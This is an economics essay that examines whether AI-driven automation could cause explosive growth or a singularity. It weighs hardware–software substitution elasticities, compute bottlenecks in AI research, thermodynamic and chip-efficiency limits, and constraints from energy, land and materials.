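| 100 | 9% | 1.65 | 28.1% | 5 | 50 |
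| 10,000 | 1% | 1.96 | 34.2% | 50 | 5,000 |

In the economy with complements, investors put a smaller share of capital into compute as it improves, because they need more ordinary machines to make use of it. If they kept half of all capital in compute, Y/K could never exceed 1 and growth could never exceed 15 per cent a year.

This result matters for the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which chip research supplies two-thirds of the feedback when AI does the same share of tasks in every sector. That feedback can continue because the model combines ordinary capital with labour, including AI labour, in Cobb-Douglas form. If compute and ordinary capital are strong complements, growth would settle at a constant rate even if chips improved forever.

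This holds only if ordinary machines eventually stop improving. If each machine does z times as much work as before, the limit on Y/K rises from 2 to 2z, so endless improvement would remove the limit. Non-programmable capital therefore prevents explosive growth only if it is an essential complement to compute and cannot improve without bound.

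## Are hardware and software complements?

The constant growth rate that Growiec expects depends on the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software, σ, being below one. If σ is exactly one, the same progress in software leads to a singularity. The derivations and worked numbers below are new unless credited to a source.

### The argument from physics

Growiec and colleagues argue that hardware and software are complements because all production requires physical action. Instructions alone cannot bake bread, for example, because the dough must be heated. They add that an essential part of output must always be material, if only to maintain the machines and keep people alive.

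This shows that hardware is essential, but that is also true under Cobb-Douglas technology. The difference is that when σ is below 1, a given output requires some minimum amount of hardware. For a bakery with equal weights on ovens and software, a million times as much software under Cobb-Douglas would let it bake the same amount of bread with a millionth of the ovens. With σ = 0.5, it would always need at least half of them, however much software it had.

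Making a loaf of bread obviously takes some minimum amount of physical action. It is less obvious that a given level of output for a whole economy does, because output adds up the value of different products, and people can shift their spending towards those that take little physical action for their price, such as films or medical advice. The physical requirements of any one product therefore don't determine σ for the economy.

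### Choosing among techniques

Each technique for making a product may need hardware and software in fixed proportions, but a firm with plenty of software can also switch to a technique that uses more of it. Charles Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, showed that when firms can choose among techniques, the distribution of ideas determines the shape of the production function. His inputs are capital and labour, but the reasoning carries over to hardware and software.

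Suppose a technique yields u units of output per unit of hardware and v per unit of software, so that Y is the smaller of uX and vS. Each new idea is a random draw of u and v. Jones assumes that both follow Pareto distributions, in which the share of ideas above a given mark falls by the same factor every time the mark doubles, however high it already is. If the two draws are independent, the number of ideas out of n that exceed both u and v is

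n · u^(−p) · v^(−r)

where p and r measure how quickly good ideas thin out. The best techniques lie roughly where this number equals one, which gives the menu

u^p · v^r = n

A firm that leaves nothing idle has u = Y/X and v = Y/S. Putting these into the menu gives

Y = n^(1/(p+r)) · X^θ · S^(1−θ), with θ = p/(p + r)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function. For example, if p and r are one and n is 100, the menu is u·v = 100. With one unit of each input, the best technique has u and v at 10, and output is 10. If software then increases to 25 units, a firm that keeps its technique still produces 10, while a firm that switches to u = 50 and v = 2 produces 50. So in Jones's model, σ is low in the short run, when firms keep their present techniques, and one in the long run, when they can switch.

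Growiec (2013), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, keeps the menu but assumes that the productivities follow independent Weibull distributions, whose upper tails are thinner. In the simplest version, the share of ideas above u is e^(−u^k). The menu becomes

u^k + v^k = ln n

and output is

Y = (ln n)^(1/k) · (X^(−k) + S^(−k))^(−1/k)

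The elasticity of substitution is now 1/(1 + k), which is below 1 for any positive k. It is 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.83 when k is 0.2.

The two assumptions differ most for exceptional ideas. Under a Pareto distribution with p = 1, half of the ideas that exceed a threshold of 10 also exceed 20, and half of those that exceed 1,000 also exceed 2,000. Under a Weibull distribution with k = 1, only about one in 22,000 of the ideas that exceed 10 also exceeds 20, and practically none that exceed 1,000 would exceed 2,000. In the Weibull case, a firm with abundant software can find only slightly better ways to economise on hardware.

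Jones defends the Pareto assumption with a result by the economist Samuel Kortum, who showed that growth models based on searching for ideas can produce steady growth only with Pareto distributions. This evidence is indirect and concerns the ideas people have found so far, not those further out in the tail. Growiec supports the Weibull assumption with extreme value theory, which gives this distribution for the smallest of many random draws. It would suit a technology that works only as well as the weakest of its many parts. In the article's appendix, Growiec shows that independent Pareto draws would return his model to Cobb-Douglas, but he considers such draws empirically problematic.

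Jones's result also depends on the draws being independent. *A new class of production functions* lets an idea's hardware-like and software-like productivities depend on each other, and the production function is then no longer Cobb-Douglas. In the fixed-proportions case, σ falls below one if ideas that are good on one side tend to be good on the other, and it can exceed one if gains on one side tend to come at the expense of the other.

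Neither model produces purely software-augmenting progress. In the Weibull version, output per unit of hardware can rise to (ln n)^(1/k) when software is abundant, where n is the number of ideas, so more ideas raise the ceiling. If k is 0.2, going from a thousand ideas to a million raises it 32-fold. If machines in a fully automated economy also add ideas in proportion to output, the rising ceiling is enough to produce a singularity whenever k is below one, even though σ is also below one. Only a limit on u, the output that any technique can get from a unit of hardware, would prevent the singularity. The Cobb-Douglas case would also no longer hold under such a limit, because each unit of output would require some minimum amount of hardware.

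### Estimates for the American economy

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, are for capital and labour. Growiec and colleagues give the usual figure as about 0.6. In a study of American patents, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk put σ between research capital and research labour at 0.7 to 0.8. Both estimates are below 1, which indicates that the inputs are complements.

Neither estimate is for hardware and software, since capital includes digital software and labour includes physical work. Correcting for this could raise or lower the estimates. Growiec and colleagues treat physical labour and physical capital as perfect substitutes, which would make capital and labour look more substitutable than hardware and software are. But they set σ between human cognitive work and digital software at only 0.36, which would have the opposite effect.

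Growiec and colleagues' own value of σ for hardware and software, 0.83, comes from a calibration that assumes the two are complements. They chose six parameters of the production function and a rate of technological progress to roughly match three averages: growth of 2.7 per cent a year, a labour share of 61 per cent, and hourly pay about 10 per cent higher for cognitive than for manual work. They also ruled out values that would have made the labour share or the pay gap fluctuate implausibly. In their alternative series, the gap between software and hardware growth is almost twice as wide, yet the calibrated σ is still 0.83. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the data hardly constrain σ.

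The next table gives the share of income that hardware would have earned under different values of σ. It uses the growth rates from their main series for 1968–2019 and a hardware share of 44 per cent at the midpoint.

| σ | Hardware's share in 1968 | Hardware's share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 51% |
| 0.83 | 42% | 46% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 42% |

To distinguish an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 from one of 1, an economist would have to detect a change of four percentage points over half a century in a share that no statistical office records. Output data would help even less, because with the same inputs and weights, the outputs of the two production functions differ by less than half a per cent throughout the period.

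Capital values weakly suggest that hardware and software are substitutes. Digital software rose from about 43 to 48 per cent of the value of American capital over these years, while becoming cheaper relative to physical capital. When an input becomes cheaper and its share of spending rises, σ is normally above one. But software was also taking over work from people, which would raise its share whatever the σ between hardware and software.

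### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and conventional inputs. If σ is above one, cheaper computing should raise capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, while productivity growth speeds up. Nordhaus found that both shares had risen in the United States, but productivity growth had not accelerated. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

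His price data make a very high σ unlikely for the period they cover. Growiec and colleagues cite his finding that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. If σ between computing and all other inputs had been 2, spending on computing would have more than doubled every year relative to spending on everything else. Even a σ of 1.1 would have raised relative spending by about 8 per cent a year.

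The tests are much less informative about σ = 1. Under Cobb-Douglas technology, income shares stay constant until the singularity, so a test based on changing shares would not detect its approach. Productivity growth also would not accelerate much until machines could supply most of the software. The absence of warning signs before 2021 is therefore evidence against an imminent singularity, but only weak evidence about the long-run value of σ.

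### Compute and researchers at AI laboratories

AI research is a closer comparison, since the computers that run experiments are hardware and the researchers' thinking is software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between the two at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024.

Whitfill and Wu ask whether AI that does researchers' work could improve algorithms explosively while the stock of computers stays fixed, which is a narrower question than the one about the whole economy. If σ is below one, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress can then explode only if φ is above one, which they find fairly implausible. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. If σ is above one,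 an explosion needs φ + λ > 1, where λ is at most one and is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much more compute per researcher firms used as researchers became more expensive relative to compute. They obtained 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes.

They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. A firm may need experiments close to the scale of its best model, and as that model grows, the same amount of compute can run fewer of them. When they used near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that firms need in fixed proportions. The two results differ because the price of raw compute fell steeply relative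 to wages, while the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. The raw-compute estimate in the last row is an exception, because it is below one (0.89) while the main estimate is above one (2.58). Its standard error is about 0.1, so it is compatible with either complements or Cobb-Douglas.

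The data on frontier experiments are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by firm and year, so they set it at one third of training compute in every case, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a firm can run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. For this reason, they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

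Better methods could also change σ. If researchers learn to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, raw compute becomes the relevant input and the higher estimates apply. A fixed gain in this skill would not be enough, because in Whitfill and Wu's model, running experiments at a thousandth of full scale allows a thousand times as many experiments but leaves σ unchanged.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It also cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that, once AI does all the research, each one per cent improvement in AI software would lead to a further 1.2 to 1.9 per cent. Progress can accelerate if this figure is above one. But if frontier experiments and researchers are strong complements, these returns shrink once compute runs short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that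 a shortage of compute for training could hold back AI even if experiments were not a bottleneck.

If hardware and software are complements, software alone could not produce an explosion. A shortage of computers still would not stop growth in an economy that can build more of them, and research could grow as fast as its stock of computers.

### When people and machines become substitutes

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec shows why an economy in which people still do essential work can give a misleading picture of one in which they don't. His model uses the two-step tasks described earlier, but σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and machines that can run software, rather than between hardware and software.

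This example has 100 workers and a σ of 0.5 between the two steps, with machines measured by the number of workers they can replace. Machines can do only the first step under partial automation, but both steps under full automation.

| Machines | Workers needed on the first step, partial automation | Output, partial automation | Output, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
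| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 0 | 150 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 198 | 5,050 |

With up to 100 machines, the two economies produce the same output. Each new machine frees a worker for the second step, so people and machines are perfect substitutes in both economies. Beyond 100 machines, no workers are left to move. Under partial automation, σ then drops to 0.5, and output can never exceed 200. Under full automation, machines work on both steps and remain perfect substitutes for people.

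In this example machines are equally good at both steps. Growiec finds that if machines are better at one step, the economy that becomes fully automated also passes through a stage in which σ is below one, because machines do all of that step and people do all of the other. As machines multiply, using them for both steps becomes profitable, and σ rises again. A low σ in today's data could therefore come from an economy with a permanent human bottleneck or from one on its way to full automation.

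Studies also disagree about how the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has changed. Growiec's work with Jakub Mućk suggests that it has been falling in the United States since the 1980s, which fits either possibility. He also cites two studies whose estimates rise over time. A rise would fit the late stage of full automation, but he thinks it very unlikely that the economy has reached that stage.

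The usual estimate of 0.6 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is therefore weak evidence about the long run. It may be low partly because machines still need people to instruct them, a need that full automation would remove, and partly because firms have not yet had time to change their techniques, as in Jones's model. Both explanations weaken the case for inferring from today's estimates that σ between hardware and software is below one, though neither shows that it equals one.

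### Weak links and fast automation

Human bottlenecks could slow growth for a long time even if they eventually disappear. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." When σ between tasks is below one, slowly improving human work limits output even after fast-improving machines have taken over most tasks. In their simulations, calibrated to American history, automation makes growth accelerate, but very gradually.

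Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Growth need not wait for the last human task to disappear, because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Suppose machines do their share of research tasks in abundance, and let j be the share that only people can do. If L researchers divide themselves evenly among those tasks, research effort is limited to

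L · j^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. The table gives this limit as a multiple of L.

| Share of tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 316 | 10,000 |

Even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), automating 99 per cent of them raises the limit a hundredfold. But if the human share never falls below 1 per cent, the limit cannot rise further. The formula also assumes that more people can speed up any remaining task, which would not be true if the last human task is a decision that one person has to make.

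How fast is fast enough depends on the link between technology and automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements and assumes that each one per cent improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent. With this assumption, the limit above grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). If new ideas are proportional to research effort times A^φ, and machine work grows fast enough not to become the bottleneck itself, a singularity requires

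φ + μ/(1 − σ) > 1

With φ = 0 and σ = 0.5, μ must exceed 0.5, so each doubling of technology must automate more than 29 per cent of the remaining human tasks. With the φ of −2.4 that Davidson and colleagues use for general productivity, the threshold is 69 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration and Davidson and colleagues' explosion are therefore compatible, as they reflect different rates at which machines take over human tasks. The historical rate may be a poor guide to the rate for AI.

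*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers only whether AI can replace human thought, not whether compute for training and experiments would be scarce. That scarcity would remain even after machines had taken over every human task. Automation does not raise the elasticity of substitution (σ) between hardware and software, however fast it proceeds.

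## How far can hardware improve?

If hardware and software are complements, software progress alone leads only to constant growth, and a singularity requires hardware that improves forever. Growiec and colleagues rule this out by counting a better machine as more capital and arguing from thermodynamics that machines cannot improve without limit. The first step is an accounting choice and makes no difference. The calculations below are new unless credited to a source.

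### A better machine as more capital

Growiec and colleagues measure the capital stock, K, by what machines can do rather than how many there are, so a faster chip adds to K. Growth under full automation then tends towards the constant rate *s·a − δ*.

That formula assumes that a unit of saving always buys the same amount of capital. If machines improve, it buys more each year. Economists call this investment-specific technical change, and Growiec and colleagues cite a 1997 paper on it by Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell. Let q be the effective capital that one unit of saving buys. Capital then accumulates by the rule

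dK/dt = s·q·Y − δK

With abundant software, Y = aK, and the growth rate is

g = s·q·a − δ

A tenfold rise in q therefore speeds up growth as much as tenfold better machines did in the earlier "post-digital" example. If q rises without bound, the growth rate does too.

The new accounting does not even change the date of the singularity. Suppose that q equals A^κ, machines do all the research, and φ and depreciation are zero. Hardware is scarce in research too, so

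dA/dt ∝ K

dK/dt ∝ A^κ · K

Dividing the second equation by the first makes K proportional to A^(1+κ) in the long run, which gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+κ)

The equation is the same as when ideas improve existing hardware. If κ is 0.5 and output initially grows by 3 per cent a year, the singularity is 100 years away in both cases. The only difference is that a better idea for running existing machines raises output at once, while a better design raises it only as people build new machines.

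Growiec and colleagues' constant growth rate therefore depends entirely on a limit to q.

### Landauer's principle

For computers, their main physical argument for such a limit is a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit of memory sets it to zero whether it held a zero or a one before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the erasure must give off heat of at least

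E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. A colder computer has a lower minimum, but on Earth, cooling it would use at least as much energy as it saved.

Ordinary computing constantly erases bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs a one only if both inputs are ones. If it outputs a zero, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and a chip that keeps only the output loses the information about which pair it was. Such operations are irreversible, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for each.

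Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for a computation that loses no information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit. It must be possible to work out the inputs of every step from its outputs, and the circuits must recover their stored energy instead of turning it into heat. Such circuits save energy by switching slowly, so a reversible computer would probably need more chips to do the same work in the same time. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) says that quantum computers and some molecular machines could also avoid the limit, but that it is uncertain when or how they will become available.

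Landauer's principle alone therefore doesn't prove that computing hardware has a limit. Growiec and colleagues' argument also requires that reversible computing remain impractical, or that some other essential part of hardware have a limit. The second condition is easier to defend. Lifting a tonne by ten metres takes at least 98,000 joules with any machine. Not all physical work has such a minimum. Moving a load along level ground takes energy only to overcome friction and drag, which better designs can reduce. But if even one essential process has a firm limit and no other process can replace it, hardware as a whole has a limit too.

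Growiec and colleagues attribute a sizeable share of productivity growth in the industrial era to faster machines and travel, and think these gains are now largely exhausted. Computing is the exception, because its speed and energy efficiency are still improving quickly.

### Computing per joule and per dollar

Past gains in computing efficiency make a limit look distant. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy needed for one useful operation has fallen by more than twelve orders of magnitude since the 1940s, from about 100 joules to around a trillionth of a joule. Growiec and colleagues describe this as a halving every year and a half over sixty years.

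Energy efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling of operations per joule every 1.5 years up to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts their doubling time at two years, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also uses a gain of about 40 per cent a year.

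*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives figures for individual NVIDIA chips. Across these chips, the energy needed for a given number of 16-bit operations falls by about 31 per cent a year, so the number of operations per joule rises by about 45 per cent a year. The last column of the table compares three of these chips with what Ho and colleagues consider the most likely limit for conventional chips.

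| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion operations | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 | 4,200-fold |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 | 380-fold |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 130-fold |

Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years and only threefold in the next four. Much of the first gain came from adding circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications used in AI, a step that designers can take only once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes such specialisation as a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily".

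Lower precision also makes chips more efficient, but these gains must end because a number cannot have fewer than one bit. When *To Store or To Regenerate?* measures each chip at the lowest precision it supports, energy per operation falls by 42 per cent a year instead of 31. Some of that fall comes from less precise arithmetic.

Computing per dollar has improved more slowly than computing per joule. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2025 estimate that each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much hardware performance each year. Computing per dollar is the closer measure of q, the amount of effective capital that a given amount of saving buys. Performance per chip overstates q because better chips have generally cost more and used more power, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* In the heyday of Moore's law, ordinary processors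 improved without these increases in cost and power use.

### The room left for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for conventional chips by adding up a chip's energy losses. The first comes from switching transistors. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for storing a bit, but a transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much to hold the bit reliably. (The paper gives the minimum as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which omits a factor of ln 2, but the error is far too small to affect the result.) The simplest circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. Control circuits could raise that number to 3,000.

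The second loss comes from charging the wires between transistors. It depends on the number and length of the wires, how much charge they hold, and the square of the voltage. Shrinking transistors shortens the wires, but the charge each unit of length holds has barely changed in fifteen years. Ho and colleagues judged a third loss, current leaking through idle transistors, to be negligible.

Each of these quantities is uncertain, so they calculated the limit many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Even at that limit, each operation would use about 74,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. They assume that energy rises with the square of precision, so the limit for 16-bit operations is one sixteenth as high. This 16-bit limit is 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, the leading chip at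 the time, and about 130 times that of the B200.

If energy per operation keeps falling by 31 per cent a year, conventional chips will reach this limit around 2037. One standard deviation of uncertainty in the limit is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 2033 to 2041. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a much lower limit, about 10^13 operations per joule. That would leave room for only a fourfold improvement over the B200, which would take about four years at the same pace. Ho and colleagues set out the inputs to their estimate, which makes it easier to check, but they deliberately chose optimistic assumptions such as 4-bit precision and little overhead.

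New kinds of hardware could go further. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible, optical and analogue computing, as well as designs that combine memory with processing. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates how much further improvement these would allow. It assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, so Landauer's principle would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, roughly three million times its figure for today's chips. Reversible computing might exceed that.

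### From energy to capital

A limit on work per joule limits q only if energy costs something, as it does when people have to build power plants or solar panels to supply it. If energy were free, chips could become cheaper forever without becoming more efficient, and each unit of saving would buy more and more computing. Growiec and colleagues' thermodynamic argument therefore fits awkwardly with their assumption that energy is abundant.

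Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 show how far q could rise at a fixed energy price. The chip cost $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. If the chip were free, the same calculations would cost $3,000 instead of $33,000, an elevenfold gain. If chips also reached the limit of energy efficiency, the electricity bill would fall to about $15, and the total gain would be about 2,300-fold. If q grew by a factor of 1.3 per year, it would take about 30 years to rise that much. Any further gain would require cheaper energy or a new kind of hardware.

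But computers are only part of the capital stock. In the earlier example where compute and ordinary machines are complements with σ = 0.5, making each unit of compute 130 times as good raises output per unit of capital only 3.4-fold, and even perfect compute would raise it just fourfold. If this example is roughly right, the ceiling for hardware as a whole depends much less on chips than on furnaces, vehicles and buildings, which people have been improving for centuries at a far slower pace.

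### The arithmetic of a ceiling

A ceiling on hardware productivity prevents the singularity but not the acceleration before it. In a fully automated economy with gross complements, a technology exponent of 0.5, no depreciation and capital that initially grows by 5 per cent a year, the formula derived earlier gives a T* of 1/(0.5 × 0.05), or 40 years. The growth rate of capital after t years is 5 per cent divided by 1 − t/40, so it reaches 50 per cent after 36 years. By then, each unit of hardware does ten times as much work as at the start. If hardware cannot improve any further, capital keeps growing by 50 per cent a year, but output growth falls from 75 to 50 per cent because hardware productivity no longer adds to it.

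| Highest productivity of hardware, as a multiple of its starting value | Ceiling reached after | Growth of capital from then on | Output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 years | 10% a year | 8 times larger |
| 10 | 36 years | 50% a year | 1,000 times larger |
| 130 | 39.7 years | 650% a year | 2.2 million times larger |
| No limit | never | singularity after 40 years | no value |

The height of the ceiling has a large effect on the final growth rate but little effect on the timing. Raising the ceiling from 10 to 130 extends the acceleration by less than four years.

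Technologies usually slow down well before they reach a limit, and chip research could run into diminishing returns long before it reaches physical limits. Suppose the ceiling is still 10 but hardware approaches it gradually. Let x be the productivity hardware would have without a ceiling, and its actual productivity be 10x/(x + 9). This also starts at 1 and tends towards 10 as x grows.

| Growth of capital reaches | With a sudden ceiling | With a gradual ceiling |
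|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | after 20 years | after 23 years |
| 25% a year | after 32 years | after 41 years |
| 45% a year | after 36 years | after 53 years |

The economy with the gradual ceiling also eventually grows by 50 per cent a year. But it is still some way short of that rate in year 40, when the model without a ceiling predicts infinite output. By then the formula for T* is a poor guide to when the economy reaches any particular growth rate.

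### Infinite output as an objection

Some critics reject these models altogether because they predict infinite output. Davidson included this objection in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and cited an example from his colleague David Roodman, who had found that a simple power law fits estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE well. If the curve continued, output would become infinite by 2047. Davidson found some of the objections he considered partially convincing, but not decisive.

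The objection has some force. If a set of assumptions implies something impossible, at least one of them is false, and the obvious candidate here is the assumption that hardware can improve forever. But many useful models fail when people extend them far enough. Constant growth cannot last forever either, yet economists don't reject forecasts of 3 per cent growth for the next decade for that reason. A model with a singularity can be wrong about the limit and still describe the acceleration before it.

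Forethought expects software, chip design and chip production each to plateau during an AI-driven acceleration in technology, possibly long before reaching the physical limit. It tries to estimate how far each could advance before it plateaus.

This reply defends the model only where the model's assumptions are roughly true, and it gives no reason to think they hold beyond today's economy. In the example above, the forecast date for 10 per cent growth is nearly the same whether the tenfold ceiling on hardware productivity is sudden or gradual, but the dates for 45 per cent growth differ by 17 years. If hardware productivity could only double, growth would never exceed 10 per cent. The impossibility of infinite output is therefore a weak argument against a moderate acceleration, but this reply does little to support an extreme one.

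### Energy, land and materials

Running more hardware takes more energy, even if each machine is as efficient as possible. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* calculates that, at present efficiency, 1 per cent of the world's power would support about 10^23 operations a second. That is only about ten times the peak capacity of the chips that manufacturers can now make in a year.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an upper limit on computing for this reason. It multiplies Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit by 1 per cent of the energy that the Earth gives off each year, which is about a hundred times what people use today, to get about 2 × 10^38 operations a year. The chips now made in a year could do about 3 × 10^29 operations a year at peak performance, so computing could double about 29 more times. *GATE* gives a very wide range for the limit, from 8 × 10^34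 to 5 × 10^41 operations a year, but this is a range of only 18 to about 40 doublings.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop the economy as a whole from growing, but they think it unlikely that this would happen soon enough to prevent explosive growth. By their figures, sunlight could supply about a thousand times as much energy as people use today, and roughly a hundred times as much land could be built on. Even without gains in efficiency, output could therefore grow about a hundredfold, which at 30 per cent a year would take less than 18 years.

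They also derive a more pessimistic figure from history. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since the early agricultural era, and in that time one major bottleneck appeared, when population stopped growing with output. On that basis, they calculate a chance of about 40 per cent that another bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster. A single past bottleneck is very little evidence, and their own estimate of the chance is substantially lower.

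Given their resource figures, the constant growth rates in the earlier examples look short-lived. In the economy with a tenfold ceiling, capital is 100 times larger when hardware reaches the ceiling in year 36. If each unit of capital still needs as much land and energy as today, buildings and machines would cover all habitable land in about year 35. If they shared the land more efficiently, energy use would reach the limit set by sunlight less than five years after hardware reaches its ceiling. Growth of 50 per cent a year would therefore last only a few years. An economy growing by a constant 35 per cent a year would reach the same energy limit after 20 years.

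Materials are harder to assess, because existing estimates reflect today's methods more than what is possible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it currently uses to support an economy 30 times the size of today's. The economy would reach that size in about a century at an ordinary growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year, and in about 13 years at 30 per cent. Either way, people would have to find substitutes, recycle more or produce things that need less material, but explosive growth would give them far less time.

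Forethought estimates that collecting all of the sun's output would provide about a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth. The speed of light would still limit the growth rate. The volume of a region that expands at a constant speed in all directions grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t a year. That is 30 per cent a year after a decade, 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years.
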